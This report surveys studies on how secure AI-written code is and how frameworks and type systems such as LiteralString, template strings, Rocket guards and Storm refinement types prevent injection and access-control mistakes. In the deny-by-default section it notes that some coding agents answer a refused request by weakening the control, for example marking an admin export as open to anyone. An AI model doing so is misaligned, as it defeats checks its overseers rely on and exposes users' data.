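*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) reports that recent studies "consistently find" more security issues in AI-generated code than in human-written code. In one of its examples, which compares solutions to programming puzzles in C, a scanner reported 11.2 percent more issues in GPT-4o's code than in people's. Earlier experiments were less consistent. The literature review in *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) describes one in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code, and another that found no significant difference. Three large comparisons from 2026 also had conflicting results.

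The study least favourable to AI is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026). They collected 787,562 functions written by people, had AI models write functions from the same descriptions, and ran the same scanner on both versions. In Python, the scanner reported a security problem in 5.6 percent of the human functions and in 5.7 to 8.0 percent of the AI ones, depending on the model. In Java, it reported one in 3.0 percent of the human functions and in 6.1 to 19.6 percent of the AI ones. In C, two models did slightly worse than people and one did better. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, so counting problems per line would make the AI code look worse.

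Most of these models are old. As a check, Improta and colleagues also gave 600 tasks to the more recent Claude Opus 4.8, and the scanner reported security problems in about a third of its answers. But the team chose tasks that tend to produce such problems, so that figure is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary work.

In contrast, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found signs of security weaknesses less often in AI agents' pull requests than in people's. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can review before accepting. Kraishan compared 7,708 pull requests from five agents with 1,225 from people, all in public GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, which are similar to likes. He searched the added lines for text patterns that suggest one of eight weaknesses, such as a password in the code or an SQL query built from strings. At least one pattern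 appeared in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5 percent, but that figure comes from only 241 pull requests, which were also far larger than the others, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people.

In the third comparison, AI and human code were roughly level. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, looked for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and matched the code beneath them with code of similar size from the same repository, written before AI first appeared there. GitHub's scanner CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. About half of these alerts were for unused or ineffective code, which is rarely dangerous. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical,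 at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code. AI code had a higher rate of these in JavaScript, a lower rate in Python and a similar rate in TypeScript.

Differences in how much people had reviewed the code could explain much of the disagreement between studies. Improta and colleagues compared a model's first draft with code that people had already published and maintained, which puts the model at a disadvantage. Mao and colleagues studied code that developers had chosen to keep, often after editing it, and they suggest that this narrowed the gap. Results also depend on which tasks developers give to agents, since they may keep work such as the login system for themselves. Kraishan couldn't separate the effect of that choice from the quality of the agents' work. The pull requests in that study date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents are well out of date.

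These studies support the claim that the unreviewed output of older models was less secure than published human code in Python and Java, but not the general claim that AI code is less secure. They also provide very little evidence about the most common class of mistake in the audit. Kraishan's eight patterns don't include a missing ownership check, and no authorisation mistake is among the most frequent findings of Improta and colleagues. None of the three studies compares whole web applications, so it remains unknown whether a vibe-coded online shop is less secure than one a person built in the same week.

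### Rates per snippet, change and application

The rates of vulnerable AI code quoted in headlines range from a few percent to over 90 percent, and much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. For short pieces of code, the highest rates come from prompts designed to elicit mistakes. Morkonda and colleagues gave seven models 81 such prompts, each targeting a particular weakness, and the vast majority of the resulting snippets had a critical or high-severity vulnerability. Livshits cites a study by Yan and colleagues, who found vulnerable code in 9.8 to 42.1 percent of cases on security benchmarks. For whole files, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files that carry signs of AI authorship. They found a detectable weakness in 12.1 percent of the files, with the highest rate in Python.

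Rates per change are lower, as with Kraishan's 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests, because many changes have nothing to do with security. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, scanned the code before and after each of 302,600 commits by AI tools. Depending on the tool, 7.5 to 14.8 percent of commits introduced at least one issue of any kind, but 89.3 percent of the issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain and are not security problems. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports that 98.53 percent of agents' "silent" pull requests, which attract no discussion, left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged. A pull request that fixed one vulnerability and added another would count as unchanged.

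| Unit | Share with at least one problem | Who counted | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet from a security benchmark | 9.8–42.1% | Yan and colleagues, cited by Livshits | Benchmark tests |
| Python function | 5.7–8.0% | Improta and colleagues | Scanner |
| File on GitHub | 12.1% | Schreiber and Tippe, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* | Automated detection |
| Pull request | 2.9% | Kraishan | Text patterns |
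| Live web application | 91% | Deng and colleagues | AI audit, then human checks |

An agent can get nearly every change right and still produce an application that an attacker can break into, because the risk accumulates across changes. Suppose that each pull request has a 2.9 percent chance of adding a vulnerability, independently of the others, and that nobody fixes any. The chance that the application has at least one after *n* pull requests is then 1 − 0.971ⁿ, which is 52 percent after 25 pull requests and about 90 percent after 80. This is only an illustration, since real changes differ in size and risk.

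Counting vulnerabilities per line of code instead of per application can reverse a ranking. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, applications with more than 20,000 lines had 12.38 vulnerabilities on average, and those with up to 5,000 lines had 2.13. Per 1,000 lines, the small applications had almost four times as many as the large ones, 0.85 against 0.22.

Counts also depend on the tool. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build 400 web applications, half of them with security requirements in the prompt. Scanners reported 6,721 findings, or about 17 per application, nearly three times as many as the confirmed vulnerabilities in the audit. But Andročec did not confirm that any of them were exploitable, and 961 were purely informational. Source-code and package scans reported 7.3 findings per JavaScript application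 and 0.6 per PHP application. This difference doesn't show that PHP is safer, because no tool checked the PHP packages for known flaws, and the scanner specific to PHP reported just four problems in 60 applications. An early version of Kraishan's text patterns flagged ordinary import statements as attacks on file paths, which inflated that category about 150-fold.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

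Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* instead starts with public vulnerabilities and checks who wrote the faulty code. Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it scanned 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of which it lists as critical or high severity. Several resemble the mistakes above. In MyTube, a stranger could gain administrator rights by registering a passkey (a login credential stored on a device). The application qui accepted requests from any website because of a CORS setting.

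Vibe Security Radar links vulnerabilities to AI tools by finding the commit that fixed each vulnerability and tracing the faulty lines back to the commit that added them. If an AI tool signed that commit, a language model assesses whether it caused the vulnerability. The method works only if the fix is public, as it was for 24 percent of the advisories, and if the tool leaves a signature. Claude Code usually signs its commits, but many tools that complete code as a developer types leave no trace, so the tracker can't show which tool is the most dangerous.

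The monthly count of vulnerabilities found in AI-generated code rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The increase may only reflect agents writing more code, or more people searching it for flaws. Nobody can turn the count into a rate, or compare it with the rate for code written by people, without knowing how much of the published code came from agents.

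The true number is almost certainly higher. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech laboratory calls the count, then 74, a lower bound. His example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. It appears to be largely vibe-coded, but most signs of AI are gone from its history, so the laboratory can confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao estimates from projects like this that the real total is 5 to 10 times what the tracker detects.

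## Does the choice of framework change how secure the result is?

More than half of the vulnerabilities in the audit by Deng and colleagues arose because the agent left out a protection that the user hadn't mentioned. Frameworks differ in whether they supply such protections by default. Django escapes output automatically, which protects a page even if the agent doesn't consider script injection, whereas an Express application lacks Helmet's headers until someone adds them.

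### Routes that start closed

Mistake C, the export that anyone could download, would have exposed nothing in an application that denies by default, which means that a route stays closed until the programmer states who may use it. The repair company could add this to Express with a short function:

```js
function addPage(path, handler, who = 'nobody') {
  app.get(path, (req, res) => {
    if (who === 'anyone' || req.user?.role === who) return handler(req, res);
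    res.status(403).end();
  });
}

addPage('/login', showLogin, 'anyone');
addPage('/jobs/:id', showJob, 'customer');
addPage('/admin/export', exportAllJobs);   // the slip: nobody gets in
```

The code relies on earlier middleware to look up the user. In the last line, as in mistake C, the programmer has forgotten to specify who may use the export. But the server now refuses everybody, including the administrator, so an agent that tests the export gets a 403 error that it can act on.

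This function covers only the routes that go through it. Most Express code calls `app.get` directly, and an agent that does the same creates an open route again. A framework can be stricter, because every route passes through it. Spring Security, the usual security library for the Java framework Spring Boot, requires a login for every route as soon as a project includes it. Django has offered something similar since version 5.1, but a project has to add `LoginRequiredMiddleware` to its settings. By default, both check only that a user is logged in, not what role the user has. Either would keep strangers out in the case of mistake C, but any customer who guessed the address could still download the whole job table.

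Even the strict version would not catch Mistake B, the missing ownership check. The job page's rule admits customers, including one who changes 42 to 43 in the address bar. Deny by default also produces more refusals, and some agents respond to a refusal by weakening the control. An agent could get the export working by writing `'anyone'` instead of `'admin'`. A reviewer or a script could still find that word next to the export, whereas a forgotten check leaves no such text to search for.

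### Twelve runs with FastAPI and Next.js

*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested whether the framework makes a difference in practice. In April 2026, two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, each built the same application three times in FastAPI and three times in Next.js 14, for a total of 12 sessions.

The application lets users upload data files as "jobs" and search them. In each session, the agent received six prompts one after another and kept working on the same code. The prompts asked for:

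1. registration and login, with users able to see only their own jobs
2. file uploads, limited to CSV and JSON files of up to 50 MB
3. a search page
4. administrator pages that answer ordinary users with a 403
5. a route for signed messages from an outside service, and a way to share jobs
6. settings for production, including which other website may read the server's responses

The prompts stated some security requirements but let the agent choose how to meet them. For example, they didn't say how to store passwords or which library to use for login tokens.

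Ong and Vikati then ran 33 tests with fixed pass conditions against each finished application. Of these, 25 checked stated requirements, for instance that the server refuses to accept `test.exe`. The other eight looked for protections that nobody had requested, such as slowing down a visitor after 20 failed logins. The scores on the 25 stated requirements were:

| Agent | FastAPI, three runs | Next.js, three runs |
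|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24, 24, 24 | 15, 23, 17 |
| Codex | 23, 23, 23 | 14, 22, 20 |

FastAPI scored 96% with Claude Code and 92% with Codex. Next.js averaged 73% and 75%, and its individual runs ranged from 56% to 92%. For both agents, the three Next.js runs were the three lowest. If the framework made no difference, this would happen by chance 1 time in 20 for one agent and 1 time in 400 for both. So the gap between these two projects is probably real, even with so few runs.

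According to Ong and Vikati, about half of the difference comes from six tests that FastAPI's ready-made parts handle. One such part, `CORSMiddleware`, deals with CORS, the rules on which other sites may read a server's responses. Before some cross-site requests, a browser sends a "preflight" request to ask for permission, and `CORSMiddleware` answers it correctly once it has the permitted address. Next.js has no such component, so both agents wrote their own code and got it wrong at least some of the time. They also had to set up file upload handling themselves in Next.js, and Claude Code's version accepted `.exe` files in two of three runs.

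Ong and Vikati write that FastAPI handles these things "automatically", which is only partly true. `CORSMiddleware` does nothing until somebody adds it to the application, and here the sixth prompt had asked for CORS. FastAPI's advantage was that it had a tested component for a job the user had requested. Its validation, which uses the Pydantic library, is closer to a real default because, without further instructions, it enforces the types that the code declares.

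The other half of the gap came from code the agents wrote themselves. Access to the administrator pages, the signature check on outside messages and the format of error messages all worked in some Next.js runs and failed in others.

### Protections that neither framework supplies

FastAPI had no advantage on the eight unrequested protections. All 12 applications passed the same three tests: they didn't reveal which email addresses had accounts, they kept downloads inside the upload folder, and they handled a negative page number. None limited login attempts or sent any of the three security headers in the test. Three applications, all written in Next.js, passed the remaining test by rejecting the password "a".

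Neither framework comes with a login system, so the agents also had to choose how to store passwords and sign tokens. Claude Code installed established packages, such as bcrypt for passwords. Codex tended to use functions built into the language, and in two runs it wrote the token code from scratch. One of those versions compares signatures with `==`, which can take slightly longer when more characters match. In theory, an attacker could use the timing to work out a valid signature, though this is difficult over a network. Django does supply password storage and login sessions, so an agent that uses them doesn't have to write this code.

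Defaults can also expose information. FastAPI publishes a machine-readable description of every route at `/openapi.json` unless the programmer turns it off. Both agents left it on, although the last prompt asked them to prepare the application for production. The description shows an attacker all 15 routes and the input each one takes, though it doesn't by itself give the attacker access.

In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) found the same pattern with another model. He had Claude Opus 4.5 write 28 small FastAPI applications without security instructions, then searched the code for particular controls. None of the applications turned off the route description, limited the rate of requests or locked an account after failed logins.

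### Problems with the experiment

The 12 sessions cover only two projects, and Ong and Vikati expect Django, Rails and other frameworks to give different results. The prompts also build on each other. If an agent makes a mistake in the login system, tests of the search and administrator pages may also fail, so a score of 15 out of 25 could reflect one early error rather than ten separate ones.

A more serious problem is that the results table marks all six Next.js applications as functional failures and all six FastAPI ones as passes. Ong and Vikati don't explain why. If the Next.js applications were partly broken, some of their failed tests may not indicate security holes. For example, a server that answers a preflight request wrongly usually prevents the company's own website from loading its data. An upload route that accepts `.exe` files is a security hole, but the total score counts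 both failures equally.

Some of the report's numbers also conflict. It gives the gap between the frameworks as 23 points, but that is the gap for Claude Code alone; the gap for Codex was 17, and the average was 20. The text says Claude Code used bcrypt in 12 sessions, although it had only six, and the counts of token libraries don't match the table. Codex seems to have lost a point on FastAPI for a password storage method that another passage says passes the test. Correcting these errors wouldn't put Next.js ahead, but they make "about half" a rough estimate.

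The Next.js project probably used TypeScript. Ong and Vikati don't say, but they mention a file called `middleware.ts`, which has TypeScript's file extension, and the standard tool for starting a Next.js project suggests using TypeScript. If it did, a project with static type checking did worse than a Python project whose framework checks values at run time.

The two projects also differed in their ready-made parts, so this wouldn't prove that types are useless. A type checker could not have caught the upload mistake anyway, since `report.csv` and `test.exe` are both strings.

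### The same application in 14 frameworks

BaxBench, the benchmark that included the insecure calculator, allows a broader comparison. Vero and colleagues wrote 28 scenarios, each describing the server side of a small application, and asked models to implement every scenario in 14 frameworks. That makes 392 tasks in six programming languages. The frameworks include Express, Django, Rails, FastAPI and Flask. Flask is a minimal Python framework that leaves validation to the programmer.

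Each scenario specifies the application's routes in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing what a server accepts and returns. The benchmark starts the finished application in an isolated container and sends it requests, first to test whether it works and then to attack it. The attacks cover 13 types of weakness. None of this depends on the programming language, so Express and Rails applications face the same tests.

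In 2025, the best model produced a working application that withstood the attacks in 37 percent of tasks. Across the models, attacks succeeded against about half of the working applications.

Models did worse in less popular frameworks. Rails and Django have more built-in protection than most of the others, but they ranked low in the results for OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models at the time. An application has to work as well as be secure to score, so a low rank doesn't show that secure defaults don't help. A model that has seen fewer Rails programs will make more ordinary mistakes in Rails. Popularity is a poor explanation for Django's rank, because Django is one of the most popular Python frameworks. Its layout may matter more, since even a small Django application normally consists of several files that have to fit together, whereas one in Flask or Express can be a single file.

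The defaults of Django and Rails also rarely help in this benchmark. Most of its scenarios exchange plain data instead of web pages, so automatic escaping rarely matters. The check for form tokens is even a disadvantage, because the test program sends POST requests without a token and a Django application has to leave the check out to pass.

### Separating design from popularity

A fairer test of a framework's design would compare two that are about equally familiar to the models, and FastAPI and Flask come close. Both are popular Python frameworks that allow single-file applications, but only FastAPI has built-in request validation. Farinha had Claude Code with Opus 4.7 write applications for all 28 BaxBench scenarios in each framework. When given no security instructions, it produced 16 FastAPI applications that worked and withstood the attacks, compared with 18 in Flask. Among the applications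 whose security tests all finished, attacks succeeded against 7 of 22 in FastAPI and 6 of 23 in Flask.

So FastAPI's validation gave no visible advantage here. With one attempt per scenario, the results can't rule out a modest advantage, and a difference of two applications in either direction could easily be chance. But they make it less likely that validation alone explains the 20-point gap that Ong and Vikati measured. The lack of ready-made parts in Next.js, or whatever caused its functional failures, is a more likely explanation.

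None of these studies kept the framework the same and changed one default, which would be the clearest experiment. For example, agents could build the same Django applications with and without `LoginRequiredMiddleware`, and researchers could count the routes that logged-out users can open. Without such a test, the case for deny by default rests mainly on how it works. Nobody has yet measured how often an agent would respond to a refused request by making the route public.

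### What a security reminder adds

A default protects an application even if nobody thinks about security, while a reminder in the prompt is meant to make the model consider it. Vero and colleagues tested a general reminder, which tells the model to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, and a specific one, which names the weaknesses that the scenario's attacks target. They call the specific reminder unrealistic, since a developer would have to know every likely mistake in advance, and use it to estimate the most that a prompt could achieve.

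Farinha reproduces the benchmark's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over the 14 frameworks. The last column divides the second by the first:

| Prompt | Applications that work | Work and withstand the attacks | Secure share of working applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Specific reminder | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

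A general one-sentence reminder added 10 points, compared with 12.5 for the specific reminder. Opus 4.5 evidently knew how to prevent many of these attacks but didn't always do so without being reminded. A framework default could cover this kind of omission.

Fewer applications worked with either reminder. Part of the reason may be that secure code can fail BaxBench's functional tests. One test registers a user with the password `pass1`, so an application that requires at least eight characters fails. Others use card numbers that don't pass the standard validity check. Farinha found these conflicts while testing his own tool, which gives models a list of security requirements. He therefore had an interest in blaming the tests, but the conflicts are easy to verify.

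His own runs with the specific reminder had mixed results. For Opus 4.5, the number of FastAPI applications that worked and withstood the attacks rose from 17 to 23 out of 28. For Claude Code with Opus 4.7, it rose from 16 to 20 in FastAPI but fell from 18 to 15 in Flask, where six fewer applications worked. Samples of 28 are too small to tell whether the reminder affects the two frameworks differently.

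### How far newer models have reduced the problem

The best score on BaxBench's original tasks was 37 percent in 2025. Opus 4.5 has since reached 56 percent, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 57 percent in FastAPI and 64 percent in Flask. Attacks now succeed against roughly a quarter to a third of the applications, down from about half. However, the Opus 4.7 figures cover only those two frameworks, both of which models know well.

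Some of the improvement could come from the models' training data, because BaxBench has been public since February 2025. Its attacks also miss many vulnerabilities. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses GPT-5 to write new scenarios, functional tests and attacks. The system accepts an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of an application and fails against a repaired version. On BaxBench's own scenarios, the new attacks flagged more than twice as many applications as the original attacks did. The researchers checked all 71 new attacks by hand and found only one that was unsound, so the original security scores were too high.

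They then used the system to create 40 new scenarios, called AutoBaxBench, and tested models on them in the same 14 frameworks. The best was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. These figures leave out attacks that exhaust the server's memory or processor, because the researchers found many of those unfair:

| Scenarios | Average number of routes | Applications that work | Work and withstand the attacks |
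|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 1.9 | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench, easy | 1 | 81% | 36% |
| AutoBaxBench, medium | 3 | 84% | 40% |
| AutoBaxBench, hard | 5 | 83% | 25% |

The stricter attacks probably account for much of the drop, since even applications with a single route did far worse than those in BaxBench. The share of applications that work hardly changes from row to row, so functional tests alone would not reveal that the hard applications are much less secure. About 70 percent of those that worked failed the security tests. Von Arx and colleagues also gave the models an agent's tools on the BaxBench scenarios, which improved the results slightly but left most of the security gap.

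*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on more recent models. It tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 24 AutoBaxBench scenarios in four frameworks: Flask, Express, Go's `net/http` and Rust's Actix. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that newer models leave fewer vulnerabilities than older ones, but the general security reminder still substantially raised the share of applications that were both correct and secure for all three models. This suggests that the agents were not already applying everything they knew about security.

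Tests by two companies that sell security products are less encouraging about the trend, though they use different tasks. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports an average pass rate of 56 percent for more than 100 models, with no clear improvement over four rounds of testing. GPT-5.5 scored 68 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70 percent. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the best agent in April 2026 solved 84.9 percent of tasks correctly but only 24 percent securely.

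Real applications are also much larger than the ones in BaxBench. *BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted 56 tasks from existing open-source software, averaging 42 operations per application. It required Python but let the models choose the framework. Its tests check whether each application follows its specification, including the rules on who may see what, but they don't attempt any attacks. GPT-5.5, the best model, met the full specification in 28.6 percent of tasks. Applications repeatedly failed to keep users' data separate, even though the specification defined which data belonged to which user.

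## Which security mistakes can a type system rule out?

In BackendForge's tests, models mixed up users' data even though the specification said who owned it. Models can fail to follow a written rule, but a type checker rejects every program that breaks its rules. However, those rules normally cover whether a value is a number or a string and which fields an object has, not who owns the data.

Once the project declares what `req.user` contains, all three mistakes in the repair company's application pass TypeScript's strictest settings, because their types are correct. The search page (mistake A) joins strings into a longer string, and `db.query` accepts strings. The job page (mistake B) uses a query with one placeholder and a list with one value. The export (mistake C) attaches an ordinary handler to an address.

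Programmers can make the type checker catch more mistakes by defining a type that only safe code can produce and writing functions that accept nothing else. The type then records a fact about the value's history, such as "no visitor wrote any of this text" or "this person passed the administrator check".

### Queries made of fixed text

Mistake A is possible because the type `string` covers both the programmer's SQL and whatever a customer typed into the search box. Srinivasan and Bleaney, in *PEP 675*, a design document for the Python language, introduced a narrower type called `LiteralString`. It covers only text that the program builds from strings written in its own source code. A database library can demand it for queries:

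```python
def query(sql: LiteralString, values: tuple = ()) -> list[Job]: ...

# Rejected: text is an ordinary str, so the finished query is one too
query(f"SELECT * FROM jobs WHERE customer_id = {customer} AND title LIKE '%{text}%'")

# Accepted: the query is fixed, and the values travel separately
query("SELECT * FROM jobs WHERE customer_id = %s AND title LIKE %s",
      (customer, f"%{text}%"))
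```

The checker treats two literal strings joined together as a literal string, and a literal string joined to an ordinary one as an ordinary string. It applies this rule through variables and function calls, so a programmer can still add `" LIMIT 10"` to a query conditionally. Bandit, a common Python scanner, raises false alarms on such queries because it checks only how the code is written. In a sample of open-source projects, Srinivasan and Bleaney found that about 67 percent of calls to a standard database function passed a literal directly. The other 33 percent passed a variable, which could be safe or unsafe, and the new type lets the checker distinguish the two.

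Placeholders can't stand for column names, so programmers are tempted to paste the customer's choice from a "sort by" menu into the query. A dictionary that maps menu entries to literal strings solves this, because the text that reaches the database then comes from the source code.

A library could instead define its own type, such as `SafeSQL`, and ask programmers to wrap each query in it. Srinivasan and Bleaney rejected this because `SafeSQL(pasted_query)` also passes the type checker. Django's `mark_safe` has the same weakness, and they suggest it too should accept only a `LiteralString`.

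None of this helps if the library's type signatures still accept any string. When the Python Steering Council approved the type in *Accepting PEP 675*, it predicted that tightening widely used functions would be a challenge, because existing code passes them ordinary strings.

Python 3.14 added another approach. Baker, van Rossum and colleagues (2024), in *PEP 750*, proposed template strings, which look like Python's usual strings with inserted values but start with `t` instead of `f`:

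```python
query(t"SELECT * FROM jobs WHERE customer_id = {customer} AND title LIKE {pattern}")
```

The result is a `Template` object, which keeps the fixed text separate from the inserted values. A library that accepts templates can send the values to the database as placeholders, so the convenient way to write the query is also safe. The library can also reject ordinary strings at runtime, which protects projects that don't use a type checker. Peck (2026), a co-author of the proposal, presents libraries that use templates for SQL and HTML.

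A template type can fail to prevent injection if templates can be joined to ordinary strings. A programmer testing a beta version of Python 3.14 wrote a query over three lines and typed `f` instead of `t` on the last one. According to the forum post *Concerned about Virality of T-Strings (PEP 750)*, Python merged the pieces into one template and treated the user's input as fixed text, which allowed SQL injection. The final design forbids joining a template directly to an ordinary string. To combine them, a programmer must write either `Template(text)` to declare the text fixed or `Template(Interpolation(text))` to declare it a value.

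Rust's database library sqlx goes further and checks the SQL itself:

```rust
let jobs = sqlx::query!(
    "SELECT id, title FROM jobs WHERE customer_id = $1 AND title LIKE $2",
    customer_id, pattern
).fetch_all(&db).await?;
```

The exclamation mark indicates a macro, which is code that runs during compilation. This one gets the type of each column and placeholder from a development database or a saved copy of its earlier responses. The build fails if a column name is misspelled or a number is passed where the database requires text. The query must be in the source code, so the pasted version of the search doesn't compile. But sqlx accepts `SELECT * FROM jobs WHERE id = $1`, the query in mistake B, because it is valid SQL. `LiteralString` and template strings accept it too.

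### HTML that only safe code can produce

Google has used types in this way across its whole codebase. Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It’s Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe how the company dealt with cross-site scripting in browser code. Under Google's rules, the line in the audited application that wrote an outside service's response into the page doesn't compile:

```ts
document.write(reply);                                   // Rejected
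safeDocumentWrite(document, SafeHtml.sanitize(reply));   // Accepted
```

Google's compilers reject `document.write`, `innerHTML` and other browser features that can run text as code. The replacement functions accept only special types such as `SafeHtml`. A programmer can get a `SafeHtml` value from fixed text, from a sanitizer that removes scripts, or from a page template that always escapes what it inserts. Another function converts any string, for cases that nothing else covers, but the compiler rejects its use unless a security expert has reviewed the code and added the file to a central list of exemptions.

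One product had ten reported vulnerabilities of this kind in the year before it adopted the rules, two in the year of the changeover and one in the year after. By the end of 2020, less than 1 percent of the company's more than one million JavaScript files had an exemption. Fewer than 0.1 percent of JavaScript changes needed a security review, and in the first months the reviewers received fewer than eight requests a week.

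These data are observational, and other security measures could have contributed to the decline. But Wang and colleagues also found that old, exempted code accounted for a growing share of the remaining vulnerabilities even as the amount of such code shrank, as we would expect if the rules were protecting new code. The figures cover only JavaScript with type annotations, because TypeScript was still too new at Google to provide enough data.

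For SQL injection, Google has a similar type called `TrustedSqlString`. *Safe Coding*, a later account of the company's methods, reports that these methods have nearly eliminated cross-site scripting and SQL injection at Google. Google's engineers are assessing their own work, and the company has advantages that most teams lack. All its code goes through one build system, code that doesn't compile can't enter the repository, and specialists are available to review exceptions. A person who vibe-codes an online shop has no such specialists, but the project's build could still ban `innerHTML`.

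Browsers can now enforce part of this through Trusted Types, a feature that grew partly out of Google's work. It lets a site make the browser reject ordinary strings for `innerHTML` and similar features. The security company PortSwigger reports that Google's engineers found no further script injection of this kind in a group of applications, including Google Contacts, after they adopted it. Because the browser checks the actual value, switching off the type checker in the source code doesn't bypass the check.

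### A handler that needs an administrator

Mistake C happened because the administrator check belonged to a router and the export route was outside it. Rocket, a Rust web framework, lets programmers attach the check to the handler's parameters instead:

```rust
#[get("/admin/export")]
async fn export(admin: AdminUser, db: &State<Db>) -> Json<Vec<Job>> {
    Json(db.all_jobs(&admin).await)
}
```

Before Rocket calls this function, it has to obtain an `AdminUser` from the request by running a request guard, a piece of code that the programmer writes once. The guard looks up the session and returns an `AdminUser` if the visitor is an administrator. Otherwise Rocket refuses the request and never calls `export`. The position of the route no longer matters, because the check is attached to the handler.

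An agent could still forget the parameter, and Rocket would then treat the export as a public page. The code above guards against this because `all_jobs`, which the function body calls, also requires an `AdminUser`. A handler without the parameter has no `AdminUser` to pass, so the compiler reports a missing argument. The easiest fix is to add the parameter, which also adds the check.

This works only if nobody can make up an `AdminUser`. In Rust, the programmer defines the type in its own module with a private field, so code elsewhere can't create one. The module that contains `all_jobs` should also keep the database connection private, because a handler that can send its own SQL can bypass `all_jobs`.

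### A query that needs an owner

For mistake B, the missing ownership check, a modest improvement is to stop using plain numbers for everything. *The Milo Way*, a programming blog, recommends "branded" types for code that agents write, as The Milo Way shows with buildings and customers. For the repair company, they would look like this:

```ts
type JobId = number & { readonly __brand: 'JobId' };
type CustomerId = number & { readonly __brand: 'CustomerId' };

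declare function findJob(id: JobId, owner: CustomerId): Promise<Job | null>;

findJob(jobId);               // Rejected: no owner
findJob(customerId, jobId);   // Rejected: wrong order
findJob(jobId, customerId);   // Accepted
```

The brand exists only during type checking, and both values are ordinary numbers when the program runs. But if `findJob` is the only way to load a job, every handler has to specify an owner.

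It doesn't have to name the right one. An agent could take the customer number from a form field, and an attacker could then fill in somebody else's. The function should therefore ask for something that a form can't supply:

```ts
export class LoggedInCustomer {
  private readonly fromSession = true;
  private constructor(readonly id: CustomerId) {}

  // Reads the session; returns null if nobody is logged in
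  static async from(req: Request): Promise<LoggedInCustomer | null> { /* ... */ }
}

declare function findJob(id: JobId, viewer: LoggedInCustomer): Promise<Job | null>;
```

The private constructor stops other code from creating a `LoggedInCustomer` directly. The private field is needed too, because TypeScript compares types by their contents and would otherwise accept any object with a suitable `id`. With both in place, code can ordinarily obtain a `LoggedInCustomer` only by calling `from`, which reads the session. The job page must now pass a `LoggedInCustomer` to `findJob`. The type checker still treats the SQL inside `findJob` as plain text, so if its author leaves out `AND customer_id = $2`, the program compiles and mistake B returns. But a reviewer has to check only that function instead of every handler that displays a job.

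Distinct types also don't ensure that two values belong together. Anthropic reported a flaw in Supabase's dashboard that let a user combine one organisation's setting with another organisation's project. Both values were of the right kind. A function could prevent this by accepting only a single value that contains both the project and its organisation, which the server creates after looking up which organisation the project belongs to.

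### Access rules inside the types

Checking the query as well requires a more powerful type system. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a logical condition attached, such as "a whole number that is not negative". Lehmann, Kunkel and colleagues (2021), in *STORM*, use such conditions to describe who may see a piece of data. Storm is a web framework for the language Haskell, and its programmers write access rules next to the definitions of the database tables. The repair company's rule, in a slightly simplified form, would be:

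```text
Job
  customer  UserId
  address   Text
  read [address] @IsOwner

def IsOwner(job: Job, viewer: User):
  job.customer == viewer.id
```

The handler for the job page contains no access rules of its own:

```haskell
showJob jobId = do
  viewer    <- authUser
  jobs      <- select (JobId ==. jobId)     -- Rejected
  addresses <- mapM (project Address) jobs
  respond (show addresses)
```

The checker infers that `select` can return any customer's job, because the only condition is the job number. The rule lets only that job's customer read the address. `respond` sends the address to whoever is logged in, so the checker has to prove that this is always the job's customer. It can't, so the build fails. If the programmer changes the query to `JobId ==. jobId &&. Customer ==. viewer`, every job it returns belongs to the viewer and the proof succeeds.

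Storm also catches less obvious leaks. Suppose prices are private and a page lists all customers with a job above 1,000 pounds. The page displays no prices, but its readers still learn something about them. Lehmann and colleagues found a real case in Disco, their video-meeting application. Users could hide which room they were in, but only people inside a room could change its topic, so a topic change could reveal that a hidden user was there. The type checker reported the conflict, which the developers think they would otherwise have missed.

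The price is extra code, called annotations, which tells the checker what each handler may read and reveal. They measured it in five applications:

| Application | Server code (lines) | Access rules (lines) | Annotations (lines) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference manager | 644 | 57 | 43 | 79 s |
| Course manager | 198 | 19 | 5 | 20 s |
| Wish lists | 334 | 21 | 20 | 27 s |
| Voltron (shared editor for classes) | 756 | 37 | 29 | 44 s |
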